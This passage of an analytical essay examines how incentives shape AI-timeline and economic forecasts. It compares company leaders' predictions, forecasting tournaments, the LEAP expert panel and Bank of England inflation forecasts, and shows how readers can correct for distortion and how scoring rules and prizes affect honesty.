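This would be shading, since official sources tend to be close to the public view. An opponent in the debate replied that Open Philanthropy studies plenty of strange topics and that science-fiction writers are paid to be entertaining. The critic answered that respectability affects how researchers argue more than what they study, but declined to make the full case and offered two features of one report as examples. Those examples are not enough to show that any forecast changed. Official definitions also have an honest use, since many old forecasts can't be scored because they lack a definition.

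The charge would be easy to test if organisations kept the dates their researchers estimated before review. If reviewers nearly always moved those dates toward the consensus, and the original dates proved more accurate, the critic would have a strong case.

Some former employees of Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, founded Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate work. People who worry about AI risk objected that Epoch's staff had gone on to speed up the technology. One proposed remedy was for such organisations to choose their staff more carefully. A critic replied that this would mean hiring people who already believe that AGI is near and dangerous, and that their forecasts would then repeat the beliefs that got them hired. The critic also pointed out that one of Mechanize's founders thinks AGI is 30 to 40 years away.

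Rejecting job candidates for their views on timelines could have a large effect on an organisation's forecasts. Suppose five researchers honestly expect AGI in 2029, 2031, 2034, 2045 and 2060. Their median is 2034. If the organisation had turned away the last two, the median would be 2031, and nobody on the staff would argue for a date after 2034.

The person who had suggested more care denied wanting to hire people based on their beliefs, and argued that an organisation could employ people with a wide range of views and still set firm rules about conflicts of interest. The critic thought that contracts of this kind would probably be illegal, and that even an informal rule, if strong enough to work, would put off people who disagreed with the group. Neither side offered evidence that Epoch had selected staff by their forecasts or that its published work had shifted as a result. An organisation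 could help settle such arguments by recording each applicant's forecast before deciding whom to hire, and later publishing the average forecasts of those it hired and those it turned away.

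## AI forecasts, their makers' incentives and their record

The people who know most about the next AI systems usually work for the companies that will sell them, so the best-informed forecasters also have some of the strongest incentives to distort their forecasts. Official bodies have no product to sell, but they can be blamed for a forecast that looks foolish. A few forecasting projects pay people to be accurate and don't attach names to their forecasts. Comparing these groups gives a rough idea of how much of the error in AI forecasts comes from incentives and how much from honest mistakes.

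### What a company gains from each forecast

An AI company's audiences reward different forecasts. Investors pay more for shares in a technology that will arrive soon and earn a lot, and engineers may prefer an employer that expects to make history. Customers want tools that work today, and may wait to buy if the company forecasts far better ones next year. An alarming forecast can persuade a government to regulate, which hurts the company if the rules slow it down but helps if they burden its rivals more. The same forecast can also become evidence in court that the company knew about a danger.

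If the institute in the running example were a company with a best estimate of 2035, it might tell investors 2032 and give 2038 to a regulator considering early rules. Either date alone might seem sincere. But if the company gave both in the same month for the same definition of arrival, at least one would be a distortion.

Companies also depend on these audiences to different degrees. In January 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that by 2026 or 2027 AI would be "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things". That August the head of Google DeepMind, Demis Hassabis, expected AGI in perhaps five to ten years. Google can fund research from its advertising revenue, while Anthropic has had to raise money from outside investors. The difference between the forecasts fits these incentives, but the comparison covers only two people, who may simply disagree.

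### Amodei's and Altman's predictions

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) collects dated predictions by company leaders, including Amodei and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. The table adds two well-known predictions, one about code and one about AI agents.

| Date | Prediction | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Amodei: AI better than almost all humans at almost all things by 2026 or 2027 | Open until the end of 2027 |
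| January 2025 | Altman: AGI will probably be developed during President Trump's second term | Open until January 2029 |
| January 2025 | Altman: AI agents may join the workforce in 2025 | Usually scored as a miss |
| March 2025 | Amodei: AI will write 90% of code within six months | Missed for code in general; later true of Anthropic's own |
| March 2025 | Anthropic: by 2027, AI will match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines | Open; closest in mathematics |
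| May 2025 | Amodei: AI could raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years | Open until May 2030; no sign of it yet |

The prediction about code had a deadline of September 2025. One of the experts whom Murphy and colleagues surveyed took it to mean all coding in the United States and called it "a fantastic dud". Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that its model Claude had written over 90% of its code contributions in September 2026, a year after the deadline, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September...* (2026). Claude may have passed 90% earlier, so the filing shows only that the change took at most 18 months at Anthropic, compared with the predicted six. Nobody has shown that the prediction has come true for American code as a whole.

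Amodei may have exaggerated to impress investors, or he may have sincerely assumed that other companies would adopt AI as fast as his own, where the engineers build the tool and have strong reasons to use it. It is impossible to tell which from the missed forecast alone.

The unemployment forecast is harder to explain as salesmanship, because it gives voters and politicians a reason to dislike the company. American unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026). But Amodei allowed up to five years and said only that AI "could" have this effect, so even 4% in 2030 wouldn't strictly prove him wrong.

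AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks eleven predictions by company leaders and other prominent forecasters. By September it had settled five and scored only one as a hit, the prediction that AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The misses include Amodei's prediction about code, Altman's about agents, and Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025.

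That 20% success rate probably makes the forecasters look worse than they are, because the site chooses the "loudest" predictions and those with the earliest deadlines tend to be settled first. The site rates three of the six open predictions as on track. If those three come true and nothing else changes, the rate will rise to 50%.

### Interviews and securities filings

Anthropic made its filing to prepare for selling shares to the public. American law makes a company liable for materially false statements in such a document. The law normally gives companies some protection for honest statements about the future, but not in a first public sale of shares.

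Amodei's prediction and the figure in the filing differ in style, as one would expect. He was talking about the future and left open whose code he meant, while the figure covers one company in one past month. Anthropic also reported that its engineers each contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024.

Liability discourages companies from publishing false numbers, but they can still choose which true ones to publish. A 45-fold increase in code is not the same as a 45-fold increase in useful software. Similarly, the share of code written by AI, even at 90%, doesn't measure its share of the whole job, because Anthropic's engineers increasingly direct and review the work, according to Infobae.

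The more careful tone of a filing doesn't show that executives are insincere in interviews, since someone can expect AGI in 2027 and still not want to defend that date in court.

### Official growth forecasts

A budget office has a reason to be cautious about AI. Faster growth brings in more tax, so forecasting an AI boom makes future deficits look smaller. If the boom doesn't come, critics can blame the office for debts that politicians took on because of its forecast. If growth turns out higher than forecast, hardly anyone complains. An institute that fears a false alarm faces the same kind of asymmetric loss.

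Government agencies and private forecasters typically expect the American economy to grow by about 2.0% a year in the medium run and 1.7% in the long run. In a survey reported in March 2026, the median forecast was 2.5% among economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, highly accurate forecasters and the public alike. The experts expected growth of around 4% if AI progressed rapidly. Ten years of 2.5% growth would leave the economy 5% larger than 2% growth would, and ten years of 4% growth would leave it 21% larger.

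The lower official figure isn't necessarily a distortion. Suppose a budget office gives rapid progress a 25% chance, and expects growth of 4% if it happens and 2% if it doesn't:

average growth = 0.25 × 4% + 0.75 × 2% = 2.5%

Its most likely figure is still 2%. The office can honestly publish that, as long as readers don't mistake it for the average.

The AI company employees in the survey had a financial interest in optimism about AI, but their median growth forecast was the same as the economists'.

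Other official bodies avoid giving a single figure. Independent experts write the International AI Safety Report, and a panel nominated by governments comments on the drafts. When reviewers disagree, a report tends to describe the range of views, which is honest but yields few predictions that can be scored for accuracy.

### A tournament in 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), whose chief scientist is Philip Tetlock, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2022. Over four months, 169 superforecasters and experts made forecasts about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other threats. As Hadshar explains, the organisers rewarded both accuracy and written arguments that improved other people's forecasts.

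Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the first 38 questions to be settled with what happened. The table shows the probabilities that forecasters gave to the progress in AI that occurred:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
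| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If the four outcomes had been unrelated, the chance of all four would have been about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' figures and about 1 in 500 by the experts'. But all four resulted from the same advances in language models, so they are closer to a single surprise than to four separate ones.

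The forecasters overestimated progress in some technologies. Green hydrogen cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, but the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. The experts also expected machines to remove 60 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually removed. A general reluctance to predict change would have led the forecasters to underestimate progress instead.

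Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters didn't beat a simple rule that extended the current trend, or even one that assumed no change. FRI points out that many questions concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities, which suits such rules. Accuracy on these questions was almost uncorrelated with views on long-term risk, so we can't tell from the results whose longer-term forecasts to trust.

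On the longer-range questions, superforecasters expected an advanced AI system, defined by four tests, in 2060, and experts expected it in 2046. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* points out that the organisers rewarded people for predicting each other's forecasts, because the outcomes would not be known in time to pay anyone for accuracy. This method has worked well in some trials, but it can also pull forecasts toward what people expect the group to say, which is a form of shading.

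A rough comparison suggests that the rewards made almost no difference to the superforecasters' answers. The organisers asked for the probability that world output would grow by more than 15% in any year before 2100, first in the tournament and later in a survey without rewards. The superforecasters' median was 2.75% with rewards and 3% without. The median for all experts fell from 16.9% to 10%, but only ten experts answered in the tournament, compared with 58 in the survey.

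### The LEAP panel

FRI's later project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), has asked the same people for forecasts about once a month since mid-2025. Its first three surveys drew on 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy researchers. Sixty superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public also took part.

Experts receive $2,000 a year for completing the surveys, and can win prizes for accuracy and for well-argued explanations. Under the scoring rules, they maximise their expected score by reporting their true beliefs. Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that large prizes for the top performers could still encourage extreme forecasts, as in the contest model. The published results contain only group figures and unnamed quotations, so readers can't blame a panelist for a bad forecast, although the organisers know who made it. Some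 panelists give up their anonymity, including one who publicly defends his numbers in Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*.

The panel has so far underestimated AI in much the same way as the tournament's participants did:

| Question | Median expert forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2030 | 75% | 97.6% on its hardest tier by September 2026 |
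| Will AI solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2027? | 10% | AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 |
| Best score in 2026 on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a programming test | 14% | 33% soon after the survey closed |

The miss was larger than the first row shows, because the experts were forecasting the three easier tiers, whereas the score, from QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), is for the hardest one.

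The Millennium Prize Problems are seven famous mathematical questions, only one of which had been solved when LEAP asked about them. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) shows that some experts gave low probabilities because the prize rules require at least two years between publication and an award, which many thought made 2027 almost impossible. Others doubted that AI could do the mathematics, and one wrote that current systems did not seem capable of this kind of creative work "at all". The proof came 14 months after the survey began. Forecasters on Metaculus, a public website, had been no bolder, though their question was harder because it was about a system working independently. In *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), 17 of them gave a median of December 2035.

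Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* notes that the new model's 33% score on the programming test was also the median forecast for 2030. The result is less dramatic than it looks because, as a reader pointed out, the test had only 15 problems. The new model solved five, while the best earlier models had each solved one and together had solved three.

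The panel's forecasts for METR's measure of task length contain a different clue. In April 2026 the best model could do software tasks of 1.5 hours with 80% success. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of that year and 8 hours by the end of 2030. In doublings, that means:

- to the end of 2026: log₂(3.4 ÷ 1.5) ≈ 1.2 doublings in 8 months, or one every 7 months
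- from then to the end of 2030: log₂(8 ÷ 3.4) ≈ 1.2 doublings in 48 months, or one every 39 months

The experts' medians imply that progress would suddenly become more than five times slower. Group medians needn't match any one person's view, but the gap is very large. Before the survey closed, METR reported a model that could manage 3.1 hours. LEAP's rewards don't favour such a forecast. The panelists probably just found it hard to believe that the trend would continue.

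### What the 23% meant

One LEAP question described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI outperforms any human software engineer and completes years of research in days. The first version of the paper stated that the average expert gave this scenario a 23% chance, and used the figure to argue that experts expected slower progress than company leaders did.

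But the survey hadn't asked for a probability. It had asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each scenario in 2030 as the best match. A blogger, titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, showed why this matters. Suppose a panelist gives rapid progress a 23% chance. She expects 85% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens, and 20% to choose it even if it doesn't. The scoring rule for this question rewards her for giving the average:

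0.23 × 85% + 0.77 × 20% ≈ 35%

Working backwards, if she had answered 23%, she would have believed that rapid progress had a chance of only about 5%.

Few panelists are likely to have done this calculation. At least one superforecaster has said he misread the question, so the published average may mix probabilities with predicted votes. FRI corrected the wording in the paper and in its launch post. Ezra Karger, a co-author, defended the question because a predicted vote can be scored in 2030, whereas people may still disagree then about which scenario came true. He also argued, fairly, that the paper's main findings rest on several pieces of evidence. For example, the median expert expected white-collar jobs to grow by 2% by 2030, which is hardly compatible with Musk's agreement that AI and robots would replace all jobs by then.

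Another critic thought the slow scenario was too fast. In it, AI could do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and robots made coffee in some homes. Respondents who expected less had no lower option, and the word "slow" may have made such progress seem like the minimum. A co-author of the report replied that "best match" covered anything slower, and that some respondents thought the slow scenario had already happened. The objection to the wording still stands, but the software part of the scenario no longer looks ambitious, because by late 2026 AI agents often finished tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

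### What forecasting projects gain

Forecasting projects also need attention and money. Open Philanthropy, which has long funded work on the risks of AI, helped to pay for LEAP. Most of the panel's forecasts were far slower than those of company leaders, which is not what a funder seeking alarming numbers would want. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement in which worry about AI is common, made up 28% of respondents but 14% of those invited. Murphy and colleagues reduced these respondents' weight to match their share of the invitations and found no meaningful change in the results.

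Projects can also disagree about how to summarise the same numbers. In February 2026 FRI published superforecasters' views on when AI would beat them on ForecastBench, FRI's forecasting test. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) objected that FRI's blog post had left out the full report's nuance and that "bullish" was the wrong word. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in AI catching up slowly, while FRI benefits when its test makes news.

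By July, FRI had found that AI systems were probably level with skilled human forecasters on the test, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026). A year earlier, de Neufville had written that the best models couldn't compete with the best people. He now works with an AI forecasting company, but he publicly acknowledged changing his mind.

Most other groups have moved their dates earlier too. In a 2023 survey by Stein-Perlman, Salvatier and colleagues, 2,778 AI researchers saw an even chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, 13 years earlier than in a survey the year before. LEAP's superforecasters and experts both raised their estimates of AI's impact between mid-2025 and spring 2026, the superforecasters by about twice as much as the experts. In November 2026 Nextgov/FCW's *'I was seriously wrong'* reported that the forecasting group Sentinel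 had moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. The AI Futures Project also made a large revision that month, perhaps in response to the same news.

These revisions don't show whether the previous dates were too late because of an incentive or because the forecasters sincerely believed the boom would soon slow down.

LEAP's headline date for AGI, 2050, is decades away but still earlier than its experts' forecasts imply. In spring 2026 the median expert gave that date on the assumption that AGI arrives before 2100, which experts thought 80% likely. Without that assumption, the chance of AGI by 2050 is about 40% (0.8 × 50%), and it doesn't reach 50% until the late 2050s.

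### Forecasters who got close

Some forecasters did not underestimate AI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey in which 421 people, recruited mostly through social media and a newsletter, made forecasts for the end of 2025. Half expected machines to surpass human workers at every task by 2030. Some participants are well-known forecasters, and the survey ranked participants, so they had more reason to show off than LEAP's panelists.

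| Measure, end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

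These forecasts were good for the test scores, with errors in both directions, but much too low for revenue. Part of that miss came from the survey itself, which gave an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion. The true figure was about $6.4 billion. If forecasters had applied the same growth to it, they would have said

16 × (6.4 ÷ 4.7) ≈ $21.8 billion

That would have removed about 40% of the error. The rest arose because the forecasters, who were more enthusiastic about AI than almost anyone, underestimated growth.

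Participants who expected human-level machines by 2030 did no better than the others, so the results do not show that enthusiasm makes people accurate. The participants were also forecasting only a year ahead, when rapid progress was already obvious, whereas the tournament had ended a month before the release of ChatGPT.

### Does institutional caution explain the miss?

In the earlier example, an institute forecasts 2040 for a technology that arrives in 2033, missing by seven years. If anonymous forecasters with the same evidence, paid for accuracy, had forecast 2038, they would have missed by five years without the institute's reasons for caution. That caution could then explain only about two years of the institute's error.

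For AI, it's possible to estimate the first part. The tournament's superforecasters gave an average chance of 9.7% to progress that happened, and LEAP's experts expected AI in 2030 to have a level of mathematical ability that it had already passed by 2026. Neither group had to defend a policy or please a ministry, so an official who published the same numbers in 2022 or 2025 could have been completely sincere. Institutional caution therefore can't explain the whole underestimate.

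It is unknown how much institutional caution added to the error, if anything, because official bodies have published few numbers that match these questions. *Global Trends 2040* gave no date for AGI, and the Federal Reserve attached no probabilities to its AI scenarios. There is also no institutional forecast of the Mathematical Olympiad to compare with the superforecasters' 2.3%.

One of the few overlaps is in data centre capacity. LEAP's experts expected the largest data centres to have a total capacity of 92 gigawatts by the end of 2030, well within the International Energy Agency's range of 62 to 108. The two forecasts may not be independent, so their agreement may not count as evidence against official caution. When LEAP asked about AI's use of electricity, many panelists started from published projections, including some by the Boston Consulting Group and Bloomberg. If institutions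 shade their published forecasts, people who use those forecasts will repeat some of the shading, even when they answer anonymously.

Payment and privacy may also leave old habits in place. Experts have careers outside the panel, and someone who has argued for years that AI is overhyped is unlikely to abandon that view for a chance at a prize. Superforecasters earned their title mainly on political questions, where predicting little change is often correct. That habit could explain why they gave AI progress less than half the probability that experts did. But it wasn't permanent, since by 2026 they expected AI to complete eight-hour tasks in 2028, two years earlier than the date experts expected.

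The best evidence on whether AI company leaders exaggerate comes from forecasts by the industry's employees. Murphy and colleagues made 408 comparisons among LEAP's four groups of experts and found significant differences in only 7.8%, close to what chance would produce. People in the industry therefore forecast much the same as economists when their names were kept private, while company leaders publicly predicted far faster progress. The leaders may have been exaggerating, or they may have seen more than the panelists had, since only 20 of the 76 industry panelists worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia.

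The leaders' forecasts have since proved more accurate on mathematics and coding than on jobs. Amodei's forecast about his own company's code was up to a year too early, while the panel's median forecast for FrontierMath was at least four years too late. The leaders' better record on mathematics doesn't show that they were candid, since exaggeration can offset an honest error in the opposite direction.

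FRI could already make some of the missing comparisons. LEAP's policy group includes staff from RAND, Brookings and Epoch AI. If one of those organisations published its own answers to LEAP's questions, FRI could compare them with the answers the organisation's staff gave privately.

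## Reading, correcting and redesigning published forecasts

Readers can't see an institution's best estimate, but they can often make a reasonable guess at how far the published number is from it. The Bank of England's inflation forecasts of 2022 and 2023 illustrate how to make that guess.

### Five steps for a reader

A reader should start with what the number refers to and which assumptions it depends on. *Forecast accuracy and efficiency at the Bank of England* (Kanngiesser and Willems, 2024) reports that in 2022 and 2023 the Bank forecast that inflation two and three years ahead would be substantially below its 2% target. These forecasts assumed that interest rates would follow the path markets expected, so the committee may only have been hinting that this path was too high, not predicting that it would miss its target. Today in the Markets quotes Bernanke as saying that if members think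 market rates are too high, "they will get a different forecast from what they actually think".

The next step is to list the forecaster's incentives and the direction in which each pushes the forecast, because a reader needs the direction to correct for them. Kanngiesser and Willems, who both work at the Bank, mention two possibilities. The committee may sometimes have used the forecast to signal where interest rates should go, which would push it away from 2%. The committee may also have had unspoken limits on how large a miss it would publish, which would keep the forecast close to 2%.

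Past errors can help readers decide whether to correct a forecast. Kanngiesser and Willems found that the Bank of England's inflation forecasts since late 2011 had a median error close to zero and beat simple statistical rules at every horizon. This record gives no reason to add a fixed amount to the inflation forecast. The Bank's forecasts of unemployment, economic growth and real wages tended to be too high, and simple rules did better.

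The reader should then look for a forecast of the same thing made under other incentives. In the running example, an institute that shades publishes 2037.5 and one in a contest publishes 2033.8, both from the same evidence, and the best estimate of 2035 lies between them. Real forecasters rarely have identical evidence, so the truth can fall outside such a range. For the Bank, the obvious comparison is with private forecasters, who may exaggerate to attract clients.

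The reader should adjust the forecast only after all this. If past errors show a steady bias, the reader can subtract it. The Bank's low forecasts of 2022 and 2023 need a different adjustment. They are best read as the committee's opinion about market interest rates. That opinion was not very reliable, because the committee ended up raising rates above nearly all the paths it had apparently considered too high.

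### Working back from 2037.5

Suppose the institute publishes a forecast of 2037.5. A reader knows that the public view was 2040 and that the institute's private evidence was as precise as that view. An institute that shades its forecast and expects readers to take it at face value gives its evidence a weight of 0.25. The forecast is 2.5 years earlier than the public view, so the evidence must be 2.5 ÷ 0.25 = 10 years earlier, at 2030. Because the evidence and the public view are equally precise, the best estimate is halfway between them, at 2035.

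In a contest the weight is 0.618, so the evidence points to a date only 2.5 ÷ 0.618 ≈ 4 years earlier than the public view, and the best estimate is 2038. The table also includes an honest institute and two with asymmetric losses, meaning that one kind of error counts twice as much as the other.

| Why the institute published 2037.5 | Private evidence | Best estimate |
|---|---|---|
| It fears false alarms | 2029 | 2034.5 |
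| It wants to seem well informed | 2030 | 2035 |
| It is honest | 2035 | 2037.5 |
| It wants to win a contest | 2036 | 2038 |
| It fears missing a warning | 2041 | 2040.5 |

If the reader considers the five explanations equally likely, the average best estimate is 2037.1, only 0.4 years from the published date. But the possible best estimates have a standard deviation of 2.2 years, whereas a reader who was sure of the motive would know the best estimate exactly. Not knowing the motive therefore affects the reader's certainty about what the institute believes much more than it affects the reader's central guess.

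It adds less to the reader's uncertainty about the technology itself. The standard deviation of the arrival date rises only from 7.1 to 7.4 years, because the date was already so uncertain.

The published number is also evidence of the forecaster's motive, because shaded forecasts cluster around the public view while contest forecasts spread out. If shading and a contest seemed equally likely beforehand, a forecast of 2037.5 makes shading twice as likely as a contest, and a forecast of 2030 makes a contest more than eleven times as likely as shading.

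Correcting for shading has a hidden weakness. With equally precise evidence, the calculation reduces to

best estimate = 2 × published forecast − public view

so it doubles any rounding in the published date. If the institute rounds 2037.5 to 2038, the reader gets 2036 instead of 2035. The reader also needs the right public view. If informed outsiders had really expected 2038 instead of 2040, the answer would be 2037.

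### Where correction goes wrong

An institution that knows how readers correct its forecasts can adjust for the correction, as the institute does when it moves its forecast from 2037.5 to 2038.75 once readers recognize the distortion. Similarly, a ministry that always subtracts three years from an agency's forecasts may encourage the agency to add six.

Corrections are safer when the forecaster has no chance to respond. Making forecasts more extreme improved their calibration in the Canadian intelligence reports and, according to studies Mandel and Tetlock cite, in a US intelligence forecasting tournament. In both cases, researchers made the correction after the forecasters had finished. Mandel and Tetlock also stress that correcting a bias requires knowing its direction and size, since otherwise the correction can produce the opposite bias.

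Comparing institutions doesn't remove a bias they all share. Suppose ten institutes each publish dates three years too late because they fear false alarms, and each forecast also has an independent distortion with a standard deviation of three years. Averaging the ten forecasts reduces that standard deviation to just under one year but leaves the shared three-year error unchanged.

Central banks may have this problem. Kanngiesser and Willems note that the Bank of England's forecast errors were similar to those of other central banks. This is good evidence that the Bank wasn't unusually incompetent, but much weaker evidence that its forecasts weren't distorted, because other central banks also want people to expect inflation to return to target.

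Suspicion about motives is also easy to abuse, since nearly every forecaster has some incentive to distort. A reader who dislikes an AI company's forecast can object that the company wants investment if it predicts rapid progress, or that it wants to avoid regulation if it predicts slow progress, and so never has to change their mind.

An incentive makes a forecast less informative, but rarely worthless. Suppose a reader gives a technology a 30% chance of arriving by 2030. A company would predict arrival by then 90% of the time if the technology was on track to meet that date, and 60% of the time if it wasn't. The prediction then multiplies the odds by 90 ÷ 60 = 1.5, which raises the reader's estimate from 30% to 39%. If the company would make the prediction whatever its evidence, the estimate should stay at 30%. The reader should not lower the estimate in either case just because the company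 has something to sell.

One safeguard is to decide how much to discount a forecaster before seeing the forecast. Another is to ask whether the same discount would seem reasonable if the forecast had been more welcome.

### Paying forecasters to be honest

Institutions can also change how they produce forecasts, but a reform that sounds sensible may not work. US intelligence agencies teach a method in which analysts list evidence in rows and rival hypotheses in columns, to stop them from favouring one explanation. Its developer, Richards Heuer, thought common sense was enough to justify it. Mandel and Tetlock describe an experiment in which analysts who had learned and used the method gave less coherent probabilities than untrained colleagues.

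Anonymity is probably the easiest reform, but the evidence for it is mixed, partly because forecasters often answer anonymous surveys with the numbers they have prepared for publication. Anonymity also prevents readers from giving more weight to forecasters with good records, unless the organisers track each participant with a code.

A more direct approach is to pay for accuracy. A *scoring rule* turns a stated probability and an outcome into a score. The rule is *proper* if forecasters can expect their best score by stating what they believe. The Brier score is proper. If a forecaster believes an event has probability p but states q, the expected penalty is

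p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The forecaster can't change the first term, and the second is zero only when q equals p. Someone who believes the probability is 70% expects a penalty of 0.21 for reporting 70% and 0.25 for reporting 90%.

Small changes to the rule can destroy this property. If the penalty is the gap between forecast and outcome instead of its square, the same person expects a penalty of 0.42 for saying 70% but only 0.30 for saying 100%, so the rule rewards people for sounding more certain than they are.

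Even a proper scoring rule can't fully cancel an outside incentive, because small distortions barely worsen the forecaster's expected score. Suppose organisers deduct $1,000 from a forecaster's payment for each unit of Brier penalty, and the forecaster gains $2 worth of a sponsor's goodwill for each percentage point they take off the forecast. The forecaster then does best by stating a probability 10 points below what they believe, which costs $10 in expected payment and brings $20 in goodwill. Doubling the deduction rate halves the distortion to five points, but no finite rate removes it.

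Paying for calibration alone would be worse. Marinovic and colleagues recount Foster and Vohra's proof that a forecaster who knows nothing about the subject can achieve almost perfect calibration by choosing forecasts at random in a suitably complicated way. In the running example, the organisers can't pay the institute for accuracy until the technology arrives, unless they also ask about events in the next year or two.

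### Why a prize for first place backfires

Organisers often use a proper scoring rule and then give a prize to whoever has the best score. This can undo the benefit of the rule, because forecasters then try to maximise their chance of coming first rather than their expected score. As in the contest model, a forecaster who exaggerates is less likely to be right but more likely to win alone.

Suppose 100 people forecast ten unrelated events, and all of them believe that each event has a 70% chance. If everyone says so, they all tie and each has a 1% chance of the prize. Now suppose one of them says 100% for every event. That person beats all the others if at least nine of the ten events happen, and the probability of this is

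0.7¹⁰ + 10 × 0.3 × 0.7⁹ ≈ 15%

The exaggerator is now about fifteen times as likely to win, even though their expected Brier penalty is 0.30 per event instead of 0.21. The exaggerator comes last when the gamble fails, but last place is rewarded no less than second place.

If others copy the strategy, they have to share the prize when it works. With only these two strategies available, exaggerating stops being worthwhile once about 15 of the 100 people do it. The winner will then be one of those 15 in about 15% of such contests, and their record of predictions made with certainty will look brilliant to anyone who hears only about the winner.

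Murphy and colleagues acknowledge this danger for the LEAP panel's prizes. The danger is smaller when a contest has many questions, because luck matters less, but long-range technology questions are usually few and closely related.

One solution is to pay everyone according to their own score, which removes the contest but may cost more. Another is to draw the winner by lot, with better scores buying better chances. If n people compete and each has an average score between 0 and 1 (one minus the Brier penalty), the organisers can set

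chance of winning = (1 + own score − average score of the others) ÷ n

Forecasters can then improve their chance of winning only by improving their own expected score, so honesty is again the best strategy. In the example, the exaggerator's chance falls from 1% to 0.91%, which is a very weak punishment, and the reward for skill is just as weak. Even the best forecaster nearly always loses such a lottery, so it is unlikely to satisfy a sponsor who wants to announce the world's best forecaster.

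### The Bank of England after Bernanke

Public institutions rarely pay their forecasters by score, so they need other ways to discourage distortion. Bernanke's 2024 review, which the Bank of England (2024) welcomed on the day it appeared, made 12 recommendations. One was that staff should regularly point out and explain significant forecast errors, especially those not caused by energy prices or interest rates differing from the assumptions.

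The Bank of England published its Forecast Evaluation Report in January 2026, 21 months later. *Learning from forecast errors* (Abiry, Hurley and colleagues, 2026), a technical paper by Bank staff, explains their methods and is part of a series that invites comments from outsiders. In February the Bank included lessons from the evaluation in its regular *Monetary Policy Report*, along with simulations of different interest-rate policies.

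A good review of forecast errors can find the mistaken belief that caused them. Kanngiesser and Willems used a method that Olivier Blanchard and Daniel Leigh had developed to study the International Monetary Fund's forecasts. It tests whether errors in the forecast of one quantity depend on what the same forecaster predicted for another, which they shouldn't. Blanchard and Leigh found that growth in the euro area had fallen short of the Fund's forecasts where the Fund expected the largest government spending cuts and tax rises. The Fund had apparently underestimated how much these measures would hurt growth.

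The method's results for the Bank suggested that staff and committee had underestimated how much real wage growth contributes to inflation. Both also seemed to underestimate how much higher interest rates reduce inflation, perhaps because rates influence people's expectations more than the models allowed for. Finding such an error doesn't show that it was an honest mistake, since forecasters can keep an assumption for years because it is convenient. But it is harder for the Bank to defend keeping the assumption once it has published the finding.

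Self-review also lets the people under review choose which results to publish. Kanngiesser and Willems found no bias in the median inflation forecast since 2011. According to Yahoo Finance's *Bank of England admits inflation bungle* (2026), the evaluation report said forecasts of inflation and wages had "proved repeatedly too low" since 2022. Both findings can be right, because a median over 13 years gives little weight to a few very large misses. An institution that wanted to look good could publish only the first. To its credit, the Bank published the less flattering one.

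Regular reviews might also make forecasters more timid. Staff who expect to explain every large error in public have another reason to stay close to the consensus. A review that compared the Bank's errors with those of simple rules, and credited staff for correct departures from the consensus, would reduce that risk.

Bernanke's review did less to separate the views of staff from those of leadership. Aikman and Barwell (2026) report that economists who follow the Bank discussed at length several questions the review had left open, including whether staff should own the forecast and whether committee members should publish their preferred interest rates. In February 2026 the committee split 5–4 over whether to hold the interest rate at 3.75%, but the Bank published a single central projection.

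Publishing a staff forecast next to the committee's would let readers see what the committee had changed. But staff would then be writing for the public and might start to skew their own numbers, and journalists would treat every difference as a dispute. The Federal Reserve avoids some of this by releasing its staff forecasts about five years later, when a difference can no longer move markets. That delay is too long for anyone who needs to correct the current forecast.

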